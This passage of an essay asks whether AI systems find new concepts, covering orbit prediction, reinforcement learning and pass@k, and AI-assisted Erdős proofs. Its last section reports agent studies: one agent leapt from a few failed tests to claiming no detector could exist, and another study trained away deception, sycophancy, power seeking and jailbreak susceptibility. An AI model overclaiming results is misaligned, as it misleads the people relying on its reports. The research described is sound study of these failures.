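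For example, on a clock with seven positions, the successive powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 is therefore the same as multiplying 3² by 3³, which can be done by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁵, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 times 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7. Once the researchers described the numbers by their exponents, the network's method for multiplication looked as simple as its method for addition.

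The network had a useful representation, but people could not see it until they changed their own representation. This limits what such a case can show about discovery, because a conceptual insight should let others understand something, and these networks could only produce right answers. People had to identify the concept, which they did by recognising mathematics they already knew.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

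Planetary motion is a harder test. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, and Newton's law of gravity explains why it moves that way and applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. Its predictions were very accurate even a hundred steps ahead, where its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

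Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalised from a little new data, rather than looking for Newton's law inside it, because anyone who understands gravity should need only a few examples to predict forces. They first trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force across about 10,000 simulated systems. A program searched for the formula that best fitted each of five samples of its predictions. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

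| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas, since the search returns the best short expression for any set of numbers, and noisy predictions will produce odd expressions. The safer conclusion is that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

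Vafa and colleagues checked that the test could be passed by running a control that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples. But the control was given the variables in which the law is simple, and finding those variables was the hard part of the network's task. In another variant, they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which should have made gravity's effects easier to notice, but the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still not Newton's law.

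Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why good prediction is not enough. They trained networks on lists of moves, and nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Two different positions can allow the same moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move gains little by telling them apart. Training teaches a network the distinctions that reduce its error, and those may be coarser than the ones a scientist wants.

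The networks had still learned something useful for another task. A transformer already trained on Othello moves correctly identified which player had more pieces on the board 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. Small adjustments had built a useful representation of the game, though not a full picture of the board.

General language models did not do much better on forces, although their training data contained Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits from five solar systems, with 450 positions in each and the true force at ten of them. The prompt described the orbit but did not identify the extra numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to these predictions were simpler than those from the specialised network, but Vafa and colleagues warn that this may be because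 the experiment was much smaller and involved no further training.

These models made a different mistake from the specialised network. They could have stated the inverse-square law if asked, but they did not recognise that it applied. All three date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics there seems to be "a long way to go".

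### Kepler or Newton, depending on the window

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from particular design choices. The first was how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. A network needs accurate distances to calculate a force that depends on them.

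More bins make the problem worse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a simple oscillation, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the internal map equally good. They therefore gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. But because the network built each prediction on the last, small errors then grew quickly, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted better than the version with bins.

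The improved network still did not arrive at Newton's law. When Liu and colleagues gave it 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions and direction of the ellipse from its internal signals almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. When they gave it just two positions, the reverse was true. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

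next = 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms describe how the planet would move without gravity, repeating its last movement. The last term is the effect of gravity, which depends only on where the planet is. A network that sees just two positions has to calculate this effect in some form, but one that sees a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

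The Keplerian network also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have kept Kepler's representation and discarded Newton's. The score for the sum-difference problem had the same defect.

Liu and colleagues show that neither small adjustments nor the transformer design prevents a network from representing forces. But people chose the restriction that produced the change, knowing that Newtonian mechanics needs only two positions. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption modest because it requires only that the future depend on the present state, not on a long history. Lemos and colleagues, whose study Vafa and colleagues mention, assumed much more when they recovered the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

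The reply also tests less than the original experiment. Every planet in it orbits a sun of the same strength, so the network never has to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues looked for the force in the network's internal signals but did not repeat the test in which the network is adapted to a new task. Vafa and colleagues had avoided examining internal signals because a quantity can be readable there even if the network doesn't use it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to know what to look for and that their network does not output Newton's equations.

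### Success within k attempts

Reinforcement learning with a verifier adjusts the weights by rewarding the model's own successful attempts, so it could in principle reward a strategy that appears in no text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning behaviours as arising spontaneously from this process. The alternative is that the base model already had these strategies, and training only makes it use them more often.

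One common version, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

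To find out whether a model could already solve a problem, researchers use a measure called pass@k, which counts a success if at least one of k attempts is right. With 256 attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so the model passes about 92% of the time. If the chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help.

Training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt but lower it over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises its success on A to 90% but lowers its success on B to zero. The average chance of solving a problem on the first attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%, which makes the model much more useful to someone who asks once. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%, because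 the trained model can no longer solve B.

### Do base models already have the solutions?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. For mathematics, they mainly used the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

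They also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could explain such results in mathematics, where a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems in one set. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

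The size of the effect depends on how long training lasts. The table shows results from Yue and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-weight model with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not seen.

| Training steps | Right at the first attempt | Right within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

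After 450 steps, the trained model's success rate had nearly tripled at the first attempt but fallen by about five points over 256 attempts. After the shorter training, the difference over 256 attempts was less than a point. Yue and colleagues also compared six training methods. Models trained with three of them slightly beat the base model over 256 attempts on these problems, and all six did on an easier test. Their statement that base models consistently win when given many attempts is too strong for these runs, because the gaps are often tiny and go both ways. Still, training more than doubled success at the first attempt while adding almost nothing over 256.

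Yue and colleagues conclude that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already in the base models. They support this by showing that a base model gives a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested only two problems. They also cite studies that found that reflective behaviour, such as checking one's own work, comes from the base model. That finding fits the better-supported part of their claim, that training mostly selected strategies the model already had.

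Their explanation starts from the enormous number of possible texts. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves and still win some games, but a model that wrote random tokens would practically never solve a mathematics problem. Training therefore has to start from a base model whose tendencies make some correct answers likely enough to be rewarded. The same tendencies keep the attempts close to what the model already does. Attempts that depart from them are usually nonsense, and training then makes them even rarer.

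Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-weight model beat its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tried. New strategies can therefore enter a model's weights through small adjustments, but here they came from the stronger model, which already had them.

### Longer training and combined skills

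A few hundred training steps may be too few to show what reinforcement learning can do. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, describes training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep its attempts varied. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. When each model was given many attempts, the gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak, and small or even negative on some mathematics where it was already strong. The starting model had already been distilled from a stronger one, so this was not a test of an untouched base model. The puzzle results are still evidence against a fixed ceiling, because nobody showed the model solutions to those puzzles during the reinforcement learning.

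In a second 2025 paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues isolated one way training might go beyond selection. They taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, such as reversing a string, and gave each operation a meaningless name. Then they used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs of operations it had not practised combining, and even to handle longer chains than it had seen in training. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not have this effect, and neither did training the model to imitate correct solutions to the combined problems.

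The model acquired a general skill here, though every operation was familiar. This matters for long problems. Suppose that a proof needs ten standard moves and a model gets each right one time in ten. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts, so it has almost no chance of succeeding within 256. If training on shorter problems raises its chance of getting each move right to 90%, it will complete the proof about 35% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' measure, this is a new ability, although training has only made old moves more reliable.

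The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so success within k attempts can only show what a model can do within a practical budget. Making old moves more reliable can bring many unsolved problems within that budget, but it can't add a move that the model never tries. If the proof needs an eleventh move that the model has no chance of making, the 35% becomes zero again.

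The latest work tries to teach models the reasoning steps they lack during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among solutions the base model can already produce. Its method first uses repeated attempts to find problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the model use the new reasoning patterns reliably. With Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, the method raised success rates both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts.

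That extended what those models could do, and it shows that reinforcement learning need not cause the fall over many attempts. But the new patterns came from the teacher, as they do in distillation. No teacher knows the answer to an open research problem, and a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from. People chose the problems in all these experiments. On an open problem, the model would have to find easier versions by itself, which the defender of repetition in the 2025 forum debate expected it to learn to do.

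## Erdős problem 1196: a proof that left the usual approach

No teacher could have shown a model how to solve problem 1196, because nobody had solved it. It is one of more than a thousand problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) that the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. On 13 April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. He told the model not to search the internet and asked for a novel and creative proof, according to the prompt included in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The model worked for 80 minutes and returned a proof that turned out to be correct.

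Models had already solved other Erdős problems, mostly with techniques from existing papers. This proof surprised specialists because it avoided the step they had all started with, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, a feature in *Nature*.

### Sets in which no number divides another

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not, because 4 divides 12. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the whole numbers from 101 to 200, since doubling any of them gives a number above 200.

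Erdős measured such sets by adding 1/(n log n) for every member n, where log is the natural logarithm. The number 2 contributes about 0.721 and the number 3 about 0.303. In 1935 he proved that this sum stays below a fixed limit for every primitive set (leaving out the number 1). He later conjectured that the primes have the largest sum, about 1.64. Jared Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved the conjecture in 2022 and told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the problem had been his constant companion for four years.

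Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets that contain only large numbers. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if every member is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. A limit below 1 is impossible because the sum for the set of all products of exactly k primes approaches 1 as k increases. Before 2026 the best upper limit was Lichtman's, about 1.399.

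### The approach since 1935

The numbers 1, 2, 4, 12 and 60 form a divisibility chain, in which each number divides the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. The probabilities that a random chain contains each member of a primitive set therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain contains every n with a probability close to 1/(n log n), this gives an upper bound on Erdős's sum.

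*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose eight authors include Lichtman and Terence Tao, describes Erdős's 1935 argument in these terms. The argument amounts to picking a very large whole number at random and multiplying its prime factors one at a time, from the smallest up. For 60, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, this gives the chain above. A chain passes through 12 whenever the large number is divisible by 12 but not by 24, which is true of one number in 24.

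For most n, the probability is roughly 1/(1.781 × n log P), where P is the largest prime factor of n. Since P is at most n, this is at least about 1/(1.781 × n log n), so the sum for a primitive set of large numbers is at most about 1.781. Lichtman's bound of 1.399 was a considerable improvement, but these chains alone could not have given it. Some sets that are not primitive also meet each chain at most once, and their sums come close to 1.781. Any argument that uses only the chains also applies to these sets, so it can't prove a bound below their sums.

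### Weights from the von Mangoldt function

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof used the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. The function gives a whole number the weight log p if the number is a power of a single prime p, and zero otherwise. The weights of all the divisors of n add up to log n. The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and only three of them have a weight above zero:

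log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log (2 × 3 × 2) = log 12

The first log 2 belongs to the divisor 2 and the second to the divisor 4, which is a power of 2. The identity holds for every n because each number factors into primes in exactly one way.

Dividing the weights by log 12 gives shares of about 28%, 44% and 28%. These are the probabilities that a new random chain goes from 12 to 6, 4 and 3, respectively. The old chain always divides by the largest prime factor, so it goes from 12 to 4.

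One version of the proof in the paper treats the shares as a flow. Every number n starts with the amount 1/(n log n) and passes all of it down in the shares just described. The number 12, for example, starts with about 0.0335 and sends 44% of it to 4. Every number also receives amounts from its multiples. For large n, a classical theorem about primes shows that the total received is almost exactly 1/(n log n), the same amount that n passes down.

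For a primitive set of numbers that are all at least x, the proof uses the region made up of the set's members and all their divisors that are at least x. No larger multiple of a member lies in this region, because that member would then divide another member, which a primitive set doesn't allow. So everything the members receive comes from outside the region, and it adds up to roughly Erdős's sum for the set. Apart from a small error, the same amount leaves the region, and it can only go to numbers below x. A number m below x receives at most about 1/(m log x) from the numbers above x. Adding 1/m over all m below x gives about log x, so the total outflow is at most about 1. Erdős's sum is therefore at most 1 plus an error no larger than a fixed multiple of 1/log x, which proves the conjecture.

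### How did the model find the weights?

Castelvecchi reports that earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in the language of probability, whereas GPT solved it in the original language. This is true of the finished proof, but the model reached it less directly. Commenters on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196* discuss a published summary of the model's reasoning. One noticed that the model considered random chains early, dropped them, looked for counterexamples, and then returned to chains with weights closer to the traditional ones. The summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function, so it omits the most important step.

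It can be reached in an ordinary way. Another participant tried to reconstruct the proof with a related model and found that the calculation simplifies if the weights of the divisors of n add up to log n. That requirement determines every weight. The number 1 must have weight zero, so 2 and 3 must have weights log 2 and log 3. The weights of 2 and 4 must add up to log 4, so 4 also has weight log 2, and 6 has weight zero because the weights of 2 and 3 already add up to log 6. As with the two labels on the chessboard, the hard part is thinking of the requirement, since the von Mangoldt function follows from it in a few lines.

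Tao thought the model had been "lucky" in one sense, because closely related chains, such as one that removes a single prime at a time, seemed to lead to formulas that don't fit Erdős's sum. Another commenter replied that there is a good structural reason why the von Mangoldt weights work, but also suspected some luck. Later attempts suggest that luck played a limited part. Alexeev and colleagues mention several proofs that Arb Research generated with GPT-5.4, and a forum comment gives the success rate as eight attempts out of ten. If that figure is right, the model could usually find the idea once someone had posed the problem.

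### What the method settled

The paper proves three other open conjectures and gives shorter proofs of some known results. The first conjecture, problem 1217, is also from 1966. Under it, any set of whole numbers that is dense enough, in a suitable sense, contains a correspondingly dense infinite divisibility chain. The second is that, among primitive sets of even numbers, the set containing only 2 has the largest sum. The third is a corrected form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin. It applies to any collection of odd primes and concerns primitive sets whose members each have at least k prime factors, all from that collection. Among these sets, the set of products of exactly k of the primes has the largest sum.

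Alexeev and colleagues also disclose how each proof began.

| Result | Status before 2026 | How the first version of the new proof arose |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | Open | Autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Problem 1217 | Open | A similar autonomous run |
| Primes have the largest sum | Proved by Lichtman | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted; people supplied the downward chain and suggested the key inequalities |
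| Banks–Martin conjecture for odd primes | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| The number 2 among even primitive sets | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |

People wrote and checked the final proofs, starting from the models' versions where that was useful. Two of the authors have ties to OpenAI, whose models they describe. Boris Alexeev lists it as his affiliation, and Kevin Barreto had said he would soon join it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. The main theorem doesn't depend on their judgement, since a version of its proof has passed the Lean proof checker.

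### Clever or original?

Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Tao thought it made explicit, for the first time, a link between the study of how whole numbers are built from primes and the theory of Markov processes, random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. He wrote that this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the one problem. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he said that earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" and, more cautiously, that the long-term significance was still undecided. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting", which he had not said of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

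Lichtman reportedly preferred to call the proof clever rather than original. A participant in an online discussion defended the distinction, arguing that mathematicians also create definitions and notation, and that "original" should describe work that contains a new concept. The model's proof applies a familiar function where nobody had thought to apply it, and contains no new definition.

People saw the wider use of the idea only after they had worked on it. Price did not know the problem's history when he gave it to the model. He sent the answer to Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant.

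Tao (2026), in a blog post also titled *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, credits the AI-assisted proofs with the key innovation, the switch to the new chain, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". The framework let mathematicians extend the idea to polynomials and permutations, and Tao imagines a "developmental anatomy of integers", a study of how a number grows as it gains prime factors. He adds that AI tools made finding and checking the proof very fast, but that relating it to past and future work still takes slow work by human experts.

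The models contributed to the extensions. Five of the remarks in the paper grew out of suggestions by GPT, although the mathematicians discarded several other suggestions. On Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858*, a contributor describes applying the method to another open question with GPT-5.4 Pro. The solution took a messy exchange with several copies of the model rather than a single prompt. A person saw where the method might apply, and the model helped to carry it out.

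### The unit distance problem

A month after Price's prompt, an internal OpenAI model solved a much more famous problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) says that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof.

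Erdős started from a square grid of points with whole-number coordinates. A point well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns the distances of 5 into unit distances. At distance √325, such a point has 24 neighbours. Larger grids allow distances with more neighbours. With n points, the number of unit distances therefore grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed. The model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, for some fixed ε above zero.

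The construction generalises Erdős's grid. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i² = −1. In this number system some primes split into factors, as 5 does into (2 + i)(2 − i), and these factors produce the many neighbours. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each number needs more coordinates.

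A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose level f has n = 100^f points, each with about 2^f neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about 100^0.15, each point has about n^0.15 neighbours at every level, and the number of unit distances grows like n^1.15. The real figures are much smaller. The gain is a fixed power of n only if the number systems do not become too sparse as they grow. A theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s supplies such systems.

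*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026), gave a shortened proof with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114. The best upper bound is still 4/3, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

### Why people had missed it

Will Sawin explains in the joint paper why small steps would not have led from Erdős's grid to the new sets. The natural generalisation is to replace the number system with another fixed one and let the grid grow. Every fixed system gives the same main growth as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that larger systems would help. The benefit appears only when the size of the system increases without limit while the other quantities stay bounded.

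A computer that scored examples would not have detected it either. By a rough estimate, Sawin's bound overtakes Erdős's only when the number of points has more than 10²⁰ digits. As in the sum-difference problem, the right design looks worse at every size anyone could test. The OpenAI model could reason about the whole family of sets without listing any of them.

Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of using larger and larger systems, but the idea frightened him because the construction can be set up in many ways and most such calculations fail. He suspects that AI systems have an advantage here because they can continue for longer without being overwhelmed. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. The model moved quickly through a vast range of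 ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

Bloom thinks the discovery needed a good mathematician who would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory well enough to see that it applied, which he considers an unlikely combination in one person. Melanie Matchett Wood goes further and believes the experts who wrote the joint paper would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them and told them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do that before the model's proof. She also warns that we can't tell from this success how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

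Timothy Gowers proposes judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, he suggests two hints, to look for a counterexample and to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin adds a third, to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded, though it might not be enough. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution to a related problem about the number of different distances. Their solution brought surprising new tools into the field.

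An unaided search needs fewer attempts when the list is shorter. But a hint that contradicts what everyone believes is worth more than its length suggests. Gowers, for example, had thought about the problem but never considered trying to disprove it.

Mathematicians thought highly of the result itself. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was less impressed when he learned that the construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, extension of the old one. He thinks it shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but notes that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

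### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model not available to the public. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledges that results without them could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, October 2026). Those results are not established theorems until other mathematicians have checked them. A Lean proof gives much stronger assurance, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript.

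At least one of the manuscripts has already led to further work. It argues that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) adapts that manuscript's method to a related question about finding many points with no unit distance between them. The acknowledgements credit Claude with noticing that part of the argument applies to a single colour. This is a small example of an AI system finding a further use for a method, in a closely related problem.

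### A new concept or an overlooked combination?

Both main results settle open conjectures, so they easily meet Wyeth's proposed standard. The stricter test is whether the solution introduced a new concept or combined known ideas in a way that people had passed over.

The proof of problem 1196 combined known ideas. The von Mangoldt function and its identity were textbook material, and mathematicians had used random chains since the 1960s to bound the size of similar collections. The model supplied the weights that make the combination work. Mathematicians, partly with the help of models, then made it a usable concept by describing it as a chain, and looked for other problems it could solve. The von Mangoldt chain is a modest conceptual insight. It made three other open conjectures reachable, and comparing it with the old chain explains where the factor of 1.781 came from.

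The unit distance proof is the harder and more famous result, but it has a weaker claim to a new concept. It did change how the problem is posed, by changing what varies and what stays fixed in Erdős's construction. But coding theorists and others had already used the same towers of number systems to build dense arrangements of points in many dimensions, and Wood complains that the model's paper did not properly cite such closely related work. Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two neighbouring problems, on the number of different distances and on unit distances in three dimensions. In Boden's terms, the proof was combinational creativity of a very high standard, in a place where specialists had stopped looking because they believed the conjecture.

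## Research agents on long runs: memory, choice of question and judgement

Erdős stated his problems precisely, and other mathematicians could check the proofs. Most researchers also have to decide what to test, notice when a line of work is failing, and judge whether a result is worth reporting. In two studies from the summer of 2026, AI agents attempted this kind of work over several days. Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents failed in one study and did better than experienced researchers in the other.

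### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for changes in the character of the data fed to a model for tables.

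Each agent had five days, later extended to six, and $3,000 for model use, rented processors and access to the web. It could start copies of itself and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The original authors then graded each agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses did badly in small tests. The tables agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion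 "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours.

Both agents added experiments and checks later, but neither started over. They could have given the question to a fresh copy with no record of the failed work, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made no novel contribution either. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

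Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The released reviews and logs make it unlikely that unfairness alone explains the grades, but stronger models might already do better.

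### Two days with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task with a clear measure of success. The agents had to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared results on a forum and a leaderboard.

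The score combined three to five public tests. For each test, it measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. It was zero if any test showed no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on a single test. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

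The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not see its results and revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The comparison shows how much repeated feedback helps, but not that the agents had better ideas.

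Most of the methods the agents found were good versions of known ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. When another model accepted only methods it rated as novel, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas had averaged about 40. The winning methods scored at least as well as before. In a broader audit, the new method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents could move away from the standard approach when required to, but they rarely did so on their own.

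### Why one task went so much better

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference can't be due to the model alone. In the study with a score, an agent learned within about half an hour whether a method had worked. In the study without one, when an experiment failed, the agent had to decide whether the fault lay with the idea or only with the experiment, and it repeatedly blamed the idea.

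The tasks differed in other ways too. Chen and colleagues' agents could run many short experiments and read one another's results, and they began each attempt in a fresh session. They also had to improve on an untrained model, which is a lower standard than the originality expected at a leading conference. The score was probably the most important difference, but no experiment has varied it alone. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

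### Can a new concept last in notes?

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it keeps nothing from a conversation except saved notes. The online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever consider the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic.

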